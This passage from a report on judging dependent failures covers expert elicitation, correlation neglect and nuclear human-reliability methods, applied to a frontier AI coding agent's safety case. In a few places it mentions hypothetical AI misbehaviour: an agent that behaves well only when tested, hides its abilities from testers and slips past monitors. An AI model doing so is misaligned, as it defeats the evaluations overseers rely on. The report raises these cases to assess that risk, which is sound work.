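| Model 1 | B | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Model 1 | G | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| Model 2 | B | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Model 2 | D | 0.71 | 0.66 |

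In three of the four cases, the chosen person beat the equally weighted average. This is some evidence that skill at judging dependence carries over, especially since the kind of question also changed between models. But it comes from 14 people and two versions of the same problem.

### Seven hydrologists and the Meuse

The most encouraging results come from Rongen and colleagues, who in July 2022 asked seven specialists in hydrology and flood risk to judge how strongly peak flows on ten tributaries of the Meuse are correlated. Each expert used the researchers' purpose-built software to draw a network and assign correlations to its arrows. The researchers had worried that ten quantities would be too many, but the experts finished within half an hour. The experts found the curves linking correlations to conditional probabilities rather abstract and asked for scatterplots instead, which the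 researchers generated.

The researchers took the true answer from 106 floods in which the flow at Borgharen, on the main river, exceeded 750 cubic metres per second. They left out one tributary, the Sambre, because including it would have reduced the usable floods to 46. The table gives three scores for each expert, and higher is better for all of them. The log-likelihood measures how probable the observed floods are under an expert's matrix. The last column gives the expert's calibration score on single quantities, from the classical model.

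| | d-calibration | Log-likelihood | Calibration on single quantities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.165 | −2,443 | 0.0008 |
| Expert B | 0.308 | −1,017 | 0.0005 |
| Expert C | 0.284 | −1,397 | 0.00000002 |
| Expert D | 0.371 | −962 | 0.68 |
| Expert E | 0.444 | −934 | 0.19 |
| Expert F | 0.411 | −993 | 0.00000005 |
| Expert G | 0.268 | −1,185 | 0.006 |
| All seven, weighted equally | 0.439 | −937 | |
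| All seven, weighted by d-calibration | 0.437 | −933 | |
| Experts E and F only | 0.468 | −923 | |

Rongen and colleagues conclude that the seven experts reproduced the observed dependence well. All seven scored above 0.15 on dependence, a score that only 5% of random networks exceed, but only two passed the usual test on single quantities. Expert F was almost the worst at judging single quantities but the second best at judging dependence.

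Random networks are a weak baseline, however. By Rongen and colleagues' formula, treating the nine remaining tributaries as independent would yield a log-likelihood of roughly −1,330. Expert C did slightly worse than that, and Expert A much worse. Expert A's correlations were generally too high, and the likelihood drops steeply when an expert claims a nearly perfect link between rivers that then behave differently. The other five experts did clearly better than independence.

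Weighting made almost no difference. The weighted average scored no higher than the plain average, even though the researchers set the weights using the same floods they used for scoring. Keeping only the two best experts raised the score from 0.439 to 0.468, but the researchers also chose that pair with hindsight.

Rongen and colleagues found that the weights giving the highest possible score, 0.506, assigned a very large share to Expert A, the worst of the seven experts. Most of the others had estimated correlations that were too low, so Expert A's high estimates brought the average closer to the true values. An expert's own score is therefore a poor guide to how much that expert adds to a panel, because it doesn't measure whether the expert's errors offset other people's.

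Averaging over more people was a safer way to improve the result. With equal weights, every possible group of four experts scored between about 0.35 and 0.50, while individuals ranged from 0.165 to 0.444. Weights started to matter when the researchers added an imaginary expert with a very low score, because the equal-weight average then included a poor matrix.

### Why the results differ so much

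The d-calibration scores from these studies aren't comparable, because the Delft pilot had six quantities and the Meuse study had nine, and it is much harder to score well with more quantities. The pilot's participants averaged about 0.5 on Model 1, against 0.32 for the seven hydrologists in the Meuse study, but that doesn't mean they were better. A better comparison is with the assumption that the quantities are unrelated. Five of the seven hydrologists clearly beat that assumption on likelihood, while the average participant in the pilot did not beat it on distance.

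Familiarity with the subject probably explains part of the gap. The hydrologists judged rivers that several of them dealt with professionally, while the participants in the pilot were statisticians and students looking at power plants in Alabama. It is also obvious why neighbouring tributaries flood together, since the same rain falls on both, and two of the hydrologists included rainfall as a separate quantity in their networks. Nobody could have reasoned this way about Model 2, because the researchers had made up its correlations.

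Morales-Nápoles and colleagues point out that Model 1 made more physical sense than Model 2 and that people did better on it, at least when they gave ratios. But Model 2 had stronger correlations, one of them 0.9, which left more room for error, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of physical sense.

The task in the Meuse study was also simpler in some ways, because all the quantities were of the same kind and the experts could see on a map which rivers were close together. Rongen and colleagues recommend testing the method on problems that mix different physical quantities and include negative correlations. In the Delft pilot, errors tended to be larger for questions with more conditions, but this was statistically significant in only one of the four sets of answers.

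Software and feedback may also matter. The hydrologists saw the consequences of each answer as they entered it. Clemen and colleagues improved their students' accuracy with training, and Werner and colleagues report that weather forecasters, who get frequent feedback on correlations, also learn to judge them well. No experiment has varied expertise, software and subject separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the good results on the Meuse.

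### From rivers to one-off failures

A reviewer of the coding agent's safety case would have few of these advantages. People have seen thousands of tall and short men, and hydrologists have watched rivers rise in many storms, but nobody has watched many safety cases fail. In his doctoral thesis, *Eliciting dependence for probabilistic uncertainty modelling*, Werner recommends asking for conditional probabilities rather than correlations when there is no population of similar cases.

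Most of the experiments also scored overall correlations, which depend mainly on ordinary cases. An exception is a 2016 study, described by Werner and colleagues, in which Morales Nápoles and others asked experts about tail dependence between the amount and duration of rain. They compared the answers with a Gumbel copula based on rainfall records. A combination weighted by the experts' dependence scores did better than the individual experts. But the extremes in that study were heavy rainstorms, which happen often enough to appear in the records.

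A moderate error in a correlation can cause a large error in the probability that two legs both fail. Suppose the quantities behind the inability leg and the safeguards leg have a true correlation of 0.17, like Chrysler and Eli Lilly, and each leg fails if its quantity is in its worst 5%. With a normal copula, the probability that both fail is about 0.005. The students' average error for the Chrysler and Eli Lilly pair was a little over 0.3. A reviewer who overestimated the correlation by 0.31 would say 0.48, which implies a joint failure probability of about 0.012. A reviewer who underestimated it by 0.31 would say −0.14, which implies 0.0013. Their risk estimates would differ by a factor of nine, although each reviewer made an error of only average size.

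The studies give mixed evidence on the conditional probability question, which suits argument legs best. It ranked fourth of six with the MBA students, but Revie and colleagues found that the similar adjusted expectation question did as well as asking for the correlation directly. Both studies converted the answers into correlations or covariances, which a safety case doesn't need to do. If the right value of P(B|A) is 0.145 and the reviewer says 0.10, the estimate is 31% too low, and so is the joint probability.

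## Why do people miss or imagine dependence?

The students in Clemen and Reilly's pilot understated the strongest correlation on average and overstated the weakest. Experiments in psychology and economics help explain both mistakes. People often overlook a relationship in data unless they expect one, and if they expect one, they may see it even when it isn't there.

In a 1982 study, Jennings, Amabile and Ross asked people to estimate how strongly pairs of things were related. People who had data but no theory rated even fairly strong relationships as weak, while people who had a theory but no data gave much higher estimates. Kunda and Nisbett found in 1986 that people do better when they know the subject and can easily score what they are judging. People could tell roughly how well one spelling test predicts the next, but they greatly overestimated how well one honest act predicts another.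 Judging whether safety arguments will fail together is more like judging honesty, because reviewers have rarely seen such an argument fail and have no natural scale for the causes, such as the weakness of a red team.

People also tend to give too much weight to cases in which both events happened, according to *Eliciting Multivariate Uncertainty from Experts* (Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles, 2018). Someone judging whether two filters fail together may remember the prompts that got past both and forget those that got past only one.

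### Counting the same evidence twice

Two newspapers that carry the same agency story supply one piece of evidence, but many readers treat it as two, a mistake economists call correlation neglect. Enke and Zimmermann (2019) measured it in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* by asking people to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container and paying them for accuracy. Four computers, A to D, each produced an unbiased but noisy estimate. Participants saw A's estimate directly and heard about the others through three intermediaries. For one group, the intermediaries passed on the estimates of B, C and D unchanged. For the other group, each intermediary reported the average of A's estimate and one other computer's, and the participants knew this.

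In one round, the computers produced 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6, where the last three are the averages of 12 with each of the other numbers. They could work out the original numbers. For example, doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12 gives 9. Someone who simply averages the four messages gets 9.88, because the 12 is in all of them and gets 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%.

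Enke and Zimmermann gave each answer a score, which is 0 for the correct average and 1 for averaging the messages as if they were independent. The table shows the median participant's score in several versions of the experiment. All but the market version had 46 or 47 participants.

| Version | Median score |
|---|---|
| Independent messages | 0.05 |
| Overlapping messages | 0.68 |
| Overlapping messages, triple the reward | 0.65 |
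| Overlapping messages, then trading in a market (144 people) | 0.69 |
| Overlapping messages, simpler task | 0.00 |
| Overlapping messages, hint to think about what the intermediaries do | 0.09 |
| Overlapping messages, advice to work out the computers' average | 0.00 |
| Independent messages, but each intermediary multiplies its number by 1.5 | 0.00 |

Carelessness does not seem to explain the error, since tripling the reward left it almost unchanged. Practice didn't help either. Error scores did not fall over ten rounds, and traders in the market version still made the error even though they learned the true value after every round.

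Most participants could do the arithmetic but did not notice that they needed to. The hint to think about the intermediaries didn't explain how to calculate anything, yet it cut the average score from 0.62 to 0.25. The median fell further, so a minority went on double-counting. Participants also had no trouble undoing a multiplication by 1.5. In another version, machines added a known number to each overlapping average, and participants typically subtracted the number but did not correct for the overlap. A reviewer could make the same mistake with the coding agent's safety case. They might trust the inability leg and the safeguards leg each a little less because the red team had only two weeks, without asking whether the same team had tested both.

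Averaging over a panel cancels out scatter between people, but it would not remove this error, because most of Enke and Zimmermann's participants erred in the same direction. When they sorted participants into two types, about 17% were close to the correct answer, with a score of 0.06, and the other 83% had a score of 0.79.

A reviewer can mistake overlapping evidence for confirmation. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent knows attacks the red team would miss, and that a clean red-team report is four times as likely if the agent knows no such attacks. After reading the report, the reviewer should lower the chance to about 6%. If the safeguards leg then presents the same findings in different words, the chance should stay at 6%, but a reviewer who counts them again will lower it to about 1.5%. Double counting makes each leg look stronger than it is, and the reviewer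 may then underestimate the chance of joint failure further by multiplying the two legs' failure probabilities as if they were independent.

### Does the error survive outside the laboratory?

Fedyk and Hodson (2019), in *When Can the Market Identify Old News?*, asked 41 finance professionals to rate the novelty of headlines about an invented company on a seven-point scale, with ten seconds for each. Some headlines repeated a single earlier one. Others combined two, such as "Argosy Q3 earnings beat expectations, but design business down", which followed separate headlines on the earnings and the design business. In both kinds of old headline, an average of 81% of the words had appeared before. The professionals rated the combined headlines 3.03, the simple repeats 2.61 and new headlines 4.52. Of the 36 who finished, 72% rated the combinations as newer than the repeats.

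The difference is modest, and ten seconds is much less time than a reviewer would have. But Fedyk and Hodson found a similar pattern in share prices, using 17 million articles from the Bloomberg terminal. When 10% of a firm's news stories were combinations of old news instead of plain repeats, the share price moved an extra 0.13 percentage points the next trading day, and the larger moves were more likely to reverse within a week. A reviewer would probably notice the same red-team report pasted into two legs, but the overlap is harder to see if each leg mixes some of the report's findings with other material.

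*Correlation Neglect on Social Media* (Huang, Jiang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment on the Chinese social network Weibo in which college students saw redundant negative posts about civil service jobs. Compared with a control group, these students viewed the jobs more negatively, by 0.16 standard deviations, and were 11% less likely to register for the entrance exams. Repetition can also influence people by keeping a subject on their minds, so this result is weaker evidence of double-counting than the laboratory results, where the two groups had equivalent information.

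People also seem more likely to miss dependence when the news is welcome. In *Motivated Mislearning*, Bolte and Fan (2022) gave people signals about their performance on an IQ test and asked how likely it was that the signals had come from the same source. Identical signals made a common source more likely, but participants didn't adjust enough for this, and they adjusted even less when the signals were flattering. A reviewer who hopes to see a model released may likewise be slow to suspect that two reassuring results have the same origin.

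The developer also chooses which evidence to present. Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022), in *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, prove that someone who can send unlimited signals to a person who never suspects any correlation can make that person believe anything. This is an extreme case, because real reviewers can ask questions and a safety case contains a limited number of tests. A reviewer could also create an overlap by asking an AI model for a second opinion. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats an AI system's judgment as independent of their own. This assumption does no harm if the two judgments are independent, but otherwise the person mistakes agreement for corroboration.

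In the laboratory, Enke and Zimmermann's participants had a diagram showing exactly how the messages overlapped, whereas a reviewer may have to discover that two teams used the same tasks or the same contractor. The participants' errors could go either way, depending on whether computer A's number was too high or too low. A developer's evidence mostly favours safety, so counting it twice will usually make a reviewer too confident. On the other hand, a reviewer has more time and expertise, and someone may ask them directly about dependence, which nobody did in the main experiment.

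Asking people directly what one fact implies about another may help a lot, because it makes them do a step they would otherwise skip. *Limited belief propagation and contingent thinking* (2026) shows in a mathematical model that people who don't work through what would follow from facts they haven't observed will treat those facts as unrelated, unless information they already have connects them. In an experiment by Kallir and Sonsino, people ignored the correlation between two assets when they chose investments, but took it into account when asked to predict one asset's return given the other's.

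Laudenbach, Ungeheuer and Weber (2023) found that investors neglected correlation when they read a description of the probabilities, but responded to it when they drew sample outcomes from the joint distribution. Reviewers can only sample failed safety cases from a model, which already relies on assumptions about dependence.

### Links that a theory predicts

Getting people to think about shared causes carries the opposite risk, because a plausible theory can make them see a link that isn't there. The psychologists Loren and Jean Chapman demonstrated this in the 1960s with the Rorschach test, in which people say what they see in inkblots. Clinicians believed that certain answers, such as seeing feminine clothing, were signs of homosexuality, which psychiatry then classed as a disorder. *Illusory Correlation* (2021) recounts how the Chapmans showed undergraduates test answers paired with statements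 about the people who had supposedly given them. They had arranged the pairs so that the two were unrelated, but the students still reported the same signs as the clinicians, presumably because both groups had the same ideas about what ought to go together.

King and Koehler (2000), in *Illusory Correlations in Graphological Inference*, found the same effect with handwriting. They paired handwriting samples at random with made-up personality profiles, and people who knew nothing about graphology saw relationships between the two.

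The Chapmans' students had evidence that contradicted their theory. Reviewers of frontier AI safety cases have almost no data on joint failures, so a mistaken theory could last longer. A model that recognises tests and behaves well only during them is a vivid example of a shared cause, since it could make the inability, safeguards and propensity legs all fail. That makes it worth considering, but how easily a reviewer can imagine it is weak evidence of how likely it is. In the earlier example, a shared cause with a probability of 0.005 raised the chance that two legs both fail to about 0.007. If vividness leads a reviewer to put the shared cause's probability at 0.02 instead, that chance rises to about 0.021.

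People also give higher conditional probabilities when they reason from a cause to its effect than from the effect to the cause. Werner, Hanea and Morales-Nápoles describe an experiment in which Tversky and Kahneman asked whether a girl is more likely to have blue eyes if her mother does, or a mother if her daughter does. If blue eyes are equally common in both generations, the two probabilities are equal, and 75 participants said so. But 69 thought the daughter's eyes were easier to predict from the mother's, and 21 thought the reverse.

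Hidden bad intentions could cause an agent to hide its abilities, so a reviewer might give the inability leg a 30% chance of failing if the propensity leg has failed, but give the propensity leg only a 10% chance of failing if the inability leg has failed. If both legs have the same marginal probability of failing, those two answers must be equal.

The cause people think of depends on the setting. If a hammer hits a watch and the glass breaks, people blame the hammer. If the same thing happens during a test at a watch factory, they more often blame the glass. Similarly, when one leg of an argument fails, reviewers with different backgrounds may blame different causes, and so disagree about whether the failure threatens the other legs.

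### Mixing up probabilities

People also easily mistake the probability of A given B for the probability of B given A. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 patients have cancer, and that a test detects 8 of them but also wrongly flags 99 of the 990 healthy patients. The chance of a positive result given cancer is 80%, but the chance of cancer given a positive result is 8/107, or about 7.5%. In 1982, David Eddy reported that doctors confused these two probabilities when interpreting X-rays.

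According to Werner and colleagues, the confusion is especially likely when people observe an effect first and have to infer its cause. The reviewer is in exactly this position when they suppose that a leg has failed and ask why. In the earlier shared-cause example, the red team was weak with a probability of 0.1, and each leg had a 23% chance of failing if it was weak and a 3% chance otherwise. The overall chance that a leg fails was 5%. If the inability leg has failed, the chance that the red team was weak is

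$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.23}{0.05} = 0.46$$

A reviewer who confuses the two conditional probabilities will say 0.23 instead. The method of listing causes then gives the safeguards leg a 7.6% chance of failing if the inability leg has failed, rather than the correct 12.2%. The estimated probability that both legs fail drops from 0.0061 to 0.0038, even though the reviewer was right about how much damage a weak red team would do.

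Some people asked for a joint probability give a conditional one instead, because they take "A and B" to mean that B follows A. If each leg has a 5% chance of failing and P(B|A) is 14.5%, a reviewer who makes this mistake will report 14.5% as the chance that both fail. The correct figure is 0.725%, one-twentieth of that.

Others judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, an error called the conjunction fallacy. When Lagnado and Sloman asked about a randomly chosen man, most participants thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had more than one heart attack than to have had more than one heart attack. Being over 55 helps explain the heart attacks, but adding that condition can't increase the number of men who fit the description. Similarly, "the agent hid its abilities from the testers and then slipped past the monitors" may sound more likely than "the agent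 slipped past the monitors", because it explains how the failure came about.

A reviewer who overestimates how often several things all happen can be too pessimistic, because they overestimate the chance that every leg fails. The same tendency can make them too optimistic about a single leg, whose claims must all be true.

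## How do nuclear and software engineers judge dependent failures?

Engineers who assess nuclear plants have to estimate the probability of accidents in which several things fail together, even though people judge dependence badly. In most of their methods, instead of estimating the probability directly, an analyst picks one of five levels of dependence, goes through a list of possible links, or states a single doubt, and a formula turns the answer into a probability. (Carmakers also have a rule-based practice, the analysis of dependent failures in the standard ISO 26262.) A fixed formula makes it easier to compare analysts' judgments, but its constants are also judgments, and engineers have checked few of them against data.

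### Five levels of dependence

Human reliability analysis estimates how often operators make mistakes, as part of a plant's risk assessment. Its best-known method is THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), which Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

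Suppose one operator forgets to reopen a valve after maintenance (error A), and a colleague who should check the valve misses the mistake (error B). The analyst first estimates P(B), the chance that the colleague would miss a closed valve if nothing connected the two errors. The analyst then picks one of five levels of dependence, each with its own constant *K*, and calculates

$$P(B \mid A) = \frac{1 + K\,P(B)}{K + 1}$$

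| Level | *K* | Weight, 1/(*K* + 1) | P(B given A) if P(B) = 0.05 | P(B given A) if P(B) = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | infinity | 0 | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Low | 19 | 5% | 0.098 | 0.051 |
| Moderate | 6 | 14.3% | 0.186 | 0.144 |
| High | 1 | 50% | 0.525 | 0.501 |
| Complete | 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 |

The formula is a weighted average of two extreme cases, one in which the second error always follows the first and one in which the errors are independent. The third column gives the weight on the first case. The 14.5% chance that the coding agent's safeguards leg fails if its inability leg has failed corresponds to a weight of 10%, between low and moderate dependence.

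Low dependence roughly doubles the probability of a second error if that probability is 0.05, but multiplies it by 51 if it is 0.001. For rare errors, the choice between zero and low dependence therefore matters far more than the choice between low and moderate, which changes the result by a factor of less than three.

P(B) has to be the probability of B without dependence on A. If an analyst enters B's overall failure rate instead, the formula can give impossible results. For example, if A happens 5% of the time and B happens 1% of the time overall, high dependence gives P(B|A) = 0.505. Both errors would then happen together 2.5% of the time, which is more often than B happens at all.

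Analysts choose the level from features such as how closely the two tasks are related in function and in space, and how soon one follows the other (Yang and Park, 2026, *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*). In SPAR-H, a later method that also uses THERP's levels, analysts consider whether the same crew does both tasks, whether the tasks are close in time and place, and whether the crew gets new cues in between. Blackman and Boring, in *Assessing Dependency in SPAR-H*, argue that analysts should not expect to apply dependence often, and give guidance to prevent its overuse.

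Nobody seems to have published how often two analysts choose the same level of dependence for the same pair of errors. *Dynamic Approach to Dependency Analysis in Human Reliability Analysis*, by Ahn, Heo and colleagues, lists the subjectivity of expert evaluation among the problems of methods that follow THERP. If one analyst chose zero dependence and another chose low dependence for a second error with a probability of 0.001, their estimates of the joint probability would differ by a factor of 51.

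### Testing the weights on student operators

Yang and Park report that the 5%, 14.3% and 50% weights never had a documented technical basis. The handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Most other methods of human reliability analysis also adopted THERP's approach to dependence. *Dependency definitions for quantitative human reliability analysis* (2022) states that the basic concept is nearly 60 years old and that no one has seriously assessed whether it is right.

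Yang and Park have made a first attempt to estimate the weights from data. Student operators raised a simulated reactor from 2% to 50% power, and the researchers counted how often the same student got both of two actions wrong. Rearranging THERP's formula gives the weight:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{P(B \mid A) - P(B)}{1 - P(B)}$$

They list eight pairs of actions as examples, with weights from 20% to 100%. All eight are above THERP's weight for moderate dependence, but this is weak evidence that the usual values are too low, because each pair rests on 12 to 16 trials and only one or two joint failures. For the pair with a weight of 20%, five students got the first action wrong and one of them also got the second wrong, so the true conditional probability could be anything from about 1% to 70%. The list also includes only pairs that failed together at least once, so it gives no information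 about pairs that never did.

The results also depend heavily on the value of P(B), which Yang and Park took from SPAR-H as 0.001. They did not use the failure rates from the experiment because they reasoned that earlier errors had already raised them. In one pair, the students got the second action wrong in 53% of the cases where they had got the first wrong, which gives a weight of 53% with P(B) at 0.001. But they got the second action wrong in a third of all trials, and using a third for P(B) lowers the weight to 30%.

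Yang and Park also looked for features that predict the weight. It was about 26 percentage points lower when the two actions were in different windows of the control display, which fits the usual rule that tasks in different places are less dependent. However, it was about 28 points higher when the actions required different kinds of thinking. Yang and Park suggest that such actions were often successive stages of one task, such as a diagnosis and the response to it. If so, tasks that look very different can still be closely linked. Yang and Park call the analysis preliminary.

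The doctoral dissertation *Improving the Foundational Knowledge of Dependency in Human Reliability Analysis* uses records of crews in a full-scale reactor simulator to fill in a causal model of their errors, without asking experts for any probabilities.

### Asking what the first error changes

The NRC's newer guidance replaces the five levels with questions about causes. In *Integrated Human Event Analysis System Dependency Analysis Guidance (IDHEAS-DEP)*, Kichline, Xing and Chang (2021) tell the analyst to work out how the first error would change the conditions for the second task. The analyst starts by checking for five relationships:

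- The two tasks involve the same functions or systems.
- They are close together in time.
- The same people do them.
- They happen in the same location.
- They follow the same procedure.

If none of these applies, the analyst treats the errors as independent. If a faulty procedure is likely to have caused the first error, the second task uses the same procedure, and nobody has an opportunity to recover in between, the second error is certain. In all other cases, the analyst goes through a list of ways in which the first error could make the second more likely. Each has a low, medium and high value. For example, if the same crew does both tasks and the first error gives it a wrong idea of what is happening, the values are 0.05, 0.1 and 0.3. The analyst combines the values that apply, *d*₁ to *d*ₘ, with the second error's own probability:

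$$P(B \mid A) = 1 - \big(1 - P(B)\big)(1 - d_1)(1 - d_2)\cdots(1 - d_m)$$

This has the same form as the noisy-OR described earlier. Suppose P(B) is 0.05, the first error gives the crew a biased picture of the situation (0.05), and the crew has two and a half times as long as it needs for the second task (0.01). P(B|A) is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.107, slightly above THERP's result for low dependence.

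The two methods differ much more for rare errors. If P(B) is 0.001 and the only link is that the first error makes the workplace noisier, the guidance adds 0.002, giving about 0.003. THERP's low level would give 0.051, 17 times as high. The guidance partly offsets this difference with pessimistic defaults. An analyst who lacks the information to rule out a link must keep it, and one who cannot choose between the three values should use the high one.

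An outsider can see which link an analyst relied on and dispute it. THERP's levels allow this only if the analyst also writes down the reasons. But Kichline and colleagues adapted the values from the NRC's method for estimating single errors, not from counts of paired errors, so the values describe how much bad conditions raise an error rate. The document is a research report, not regulatory guidance, and in its *Research Information Letter Report* (2025) the NRC asked for public comments on it by January 2026.

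The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body, has a different method. Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues (2026) explain in *Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* that the usual approach can produce tens of thousands of combinations of errors for analysts to evaluate. In EPRI's method, analysts instead group actions that a single mistake could defeat, and they must be able to explain how it would do so. For example, a crew might misunderstand the threat to a pump's seals and so take none of the actions that would protect them. Analysts then add the shared mistake to the risk model as a separate event, much like the weak red team in the earlier shared-cause model.

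If the probabilities of failing the thinking part of each action differ by no more than a factor of about ten, the analyst can use the lowest as the probability of the shared mistake. For three actions with probabilities of 0.002, 0.005 and 0.01, the shared mistake gets 0.002, whereas multiplying the three would give one in ten million. The method assumes that the action with the lowest probability fails mainly through the shared mistake, so the result could be too high if that action mostly fails for other reasons.

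EPRI's method also accounts for causes that nobody has identified. Analysts add one further event to almost every operator action in the model, which sets a minimum probability that the actions fail together. They also consider whether the crew might be working on the wrong problem. If nothing else gives a meaningful probability, Thornsbury and colleagues recommend 0.0005 when there is less than an hour to recover and 0.00005 when there is more, and they acknowledge that the uncertainty is large. Peer reviewers found no fundamental flaws in the method in spring 2026, but they wanted more documentation of the technical basis for identifying the groups.

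### Asking experts for conditional probabilities

Some nuclear studies have asked experts about dependence directly. In the 1990s, the European Commission and the NRC jointly ran expert panels on the consequences of reactor accidents, from the spread of a radioactive plume to its health effects. Their aim was to get uncertainty ranges for the inputs to two computer codes, COSYMA in Europe and MACCS in the United States. The experts judged quantities that could in principle be measured, such as the concentration of a substance downwind, because few of them would have had opinions about the codes' internal parameters.

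For pairs of quantities that might be related, the analysts used the conditional median question listed earlier. For example, they might ask, "Suppose the concentration 10 km downwind turned out to be above your median. How likely is it that the concentration at 30 km was also above your median?" Before the interviews, the analysts trained the experts to express uncertainty as probabilities.

The analysts converted the answers into rank correlations, then used minimum information copulas to draw related inputs for thousands of code runs. This method suits studying the overall spread of consequences, but these copulas can understate how often extreme values coincide. Some panels also answered seed questions, but only about single quantities.

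### Two programs that can fail on the same demand

Some reactors have two separately developed programs, called channels, either of which can shut the reactor down. A demand is an occasion when the reactor needs to shut down, and the system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand. The probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a channel or system is the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen demand.

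In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson found that independently written versions of a program failed together more often than they would if their failures were independent. One explanation is that some demands are harder than others, which can make programs fail together even if no team copied another's mistakes. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each program independently has a 10% chance of failing on a hard demand and never fails on the others. Each program then has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 0.001, but both fail on the same demand with a probability of 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, a hundred times the independent figure. If two teams use very different methods, the demands that are hard for one may be easy for the other, and the dependence could even be negative, but an assessor could rarely be sure of that.

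Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, ask the assessor for a probability distribution over the rate of joint failure, which is then updated with test results. In one example, the assessor knows that the two channels' probabilities of failure on demand are 0.001 and 0.0005, so the joint rate must be between 0 and 0.0005. They try one starting distribution that treats every value in that range as equally likely and another that concentrates on values near the middle. Both have a mean of 0.00025, so the assessor expects about half of the better channel's failures to coincide with a failure of the other. Littlewood and colleagues don't claim that either distribution is plausible.

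The table shows what the assessor should believe after 10,000 test demands, expressed as joint failures per million demands.

| | Even distribution: median | Even distribution: 95th percentile | Concentrated distribution: median | Concentrated distribution: 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 250 | 475 | 245 | 335 |
| 10 failures of one channel, 5 of the other, none together | 50 | 180 | 188 | 269 |
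| No failures of any kind | 420 | 485 | 278 | 360 |

The second row shows how much the starting judgment matters. The two assessors' medians were almost the same before the test but differ by nearly a factor of four after identical test results. Littlewood and colleagues interpret the absence of joint failures as a sign of negative correlation, because they say independence would have produced 2.5 of them. But that figure comes from the assessor's prior mean. Independence would have produced 10 × 5 / 10,000 = 0.005 joint failures, so seeing none is evidence against the strong dependence the assessor assumed, but not against independence.

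In the last row, a test with no failures makes the assessor more pessimistic. This counterintuitive result arises because the assessor is certain of each channel's pfd. Of the 10,000 demands, about 15 should have produced a failure if the channels never failed together, but only about 10 if the better channel failed only when the other did. Seeing no failures is very unlikely in both cases, but about 150 times more likely if the failures coincide. In reality, the assessor should start to doubt the pfds.

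Statisticians often choose a starting distribution that makes the calculation easy, here the Dirichlet distribution. This shortcut also fails, because the separate failures of the two channels then have no effect on the estimate of joint failure. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that there seems to be no easy way to avoid the difficulty of eliciting a starting distribution.

### "Not worse than independence"

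The assessor can also give just one number. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013) propose this in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system*, after talking to engineers who were licensing a protection system. The engineers claimed pfds of 0.0001 and 0.01 for the two channels and multiplied them to get one in a million for the system. They accepted that the failures might be somewhat dependent, but thought their claims for the channels were cautious enough to compensate. Littlewood and Povyakalo object that nobody had worked out how much caution was needed to offset a given amount of dependence.

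They ask the assessor how likely it is that the true rate of joint failure is higher than independence would give. Call this doubt *d*, and let *p* and *q* be the two pfds, with *p* the smaller. With probability 1 − *d*, the joint rate is at most *pq*. Otherwise it could be as high as *p*, because the system can't fail more often than its better channel. The probability that both fail on the next demand is therefore at most

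$$pq(1-d) + p\,d$$

If both pfds are 0.001 and the doubt is 10%, the bound is 0.0000009 + 0.0001, or about one in 10,000. This is about a hundred times the figure for independent failures, and nearly all of it comes from the doubt.

The bound equals *p* × (*d* + (1 − *d*)*q*), where the second factor is THERP's formula with *d* as the weight. Choosing "low dependence" in THERP therefore gives the same number as having a 5% doubt about independence and assuming the worst if the doubt is justified. With two probabilities of 0.05 and a doubt of 10%, the bound is 0.00725, the same as the coding agent's joint probability in the earlier examples. Only the arithmetic matches, because Littlewood and Povyakalo's doubt concerns a failure rate over many demands, and a leg of a safety case has no such rate.

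Testing lowers the bound. Suppose the system handles 2,000 test demands without failing. Littlewood and Povyakalo look for the distribution that fits the assessor's answer and gives the worst result after these tests. It has a 90% chance of a joint rate of 0.000001 and a 10% chance of some higher rate *z*. If *z* were 0.001, the tests would probably have exposed it, and if *z* were tiny it would do little harm. The worst value is in between, at 0.00054. A system with that rate would pass all 2,000 tests about 34% of the time, so the 10% doubt falls to

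$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.34}{0.9 \times 0.998 + 0.1 \times 0.34} \approx 0.036$$

The bound becomes roughly 0.036 × 0.00054 + 0.964 × 0.000001 ≈ 0.00002. This is a fifth of its value before the tests, but still about 20 times the figure under independence. The calculation treats the test demands as independent. Salako and Zhao (2022) show in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that an assessor can include doubts about that assumption too.

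A regulator can also work backwards to find the largest doubt at which a claim would still be supported. The table shows this for a claimed system pfd of one in a million, with channel pfds of 0.0001 and 0.001.

| Test demands without a failure | Largest doubt that supports the claim |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 2.4% |
| 50,000 | 11.3% |
| 100,000 | 21.1% |

Littlewood and Povyakalo think the most plausible use of their method is for a regulator to ask whether a doubt below, say, 2.4% is believable for a particular pair of channels, without having to trust an exact figure from the assessor. The engineers and regulators they spoke to were willing to say things like "I am 90% confident that failures of these channels will be independent". Littlewood and Povyakalo consider that the wrong claim to make, because exact independence is a single point in a continuous range, but they take it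 as a sign that such people might be able to state a doubt. They also admit that it may be hard to support the number with evidence about how a system was designed and built.

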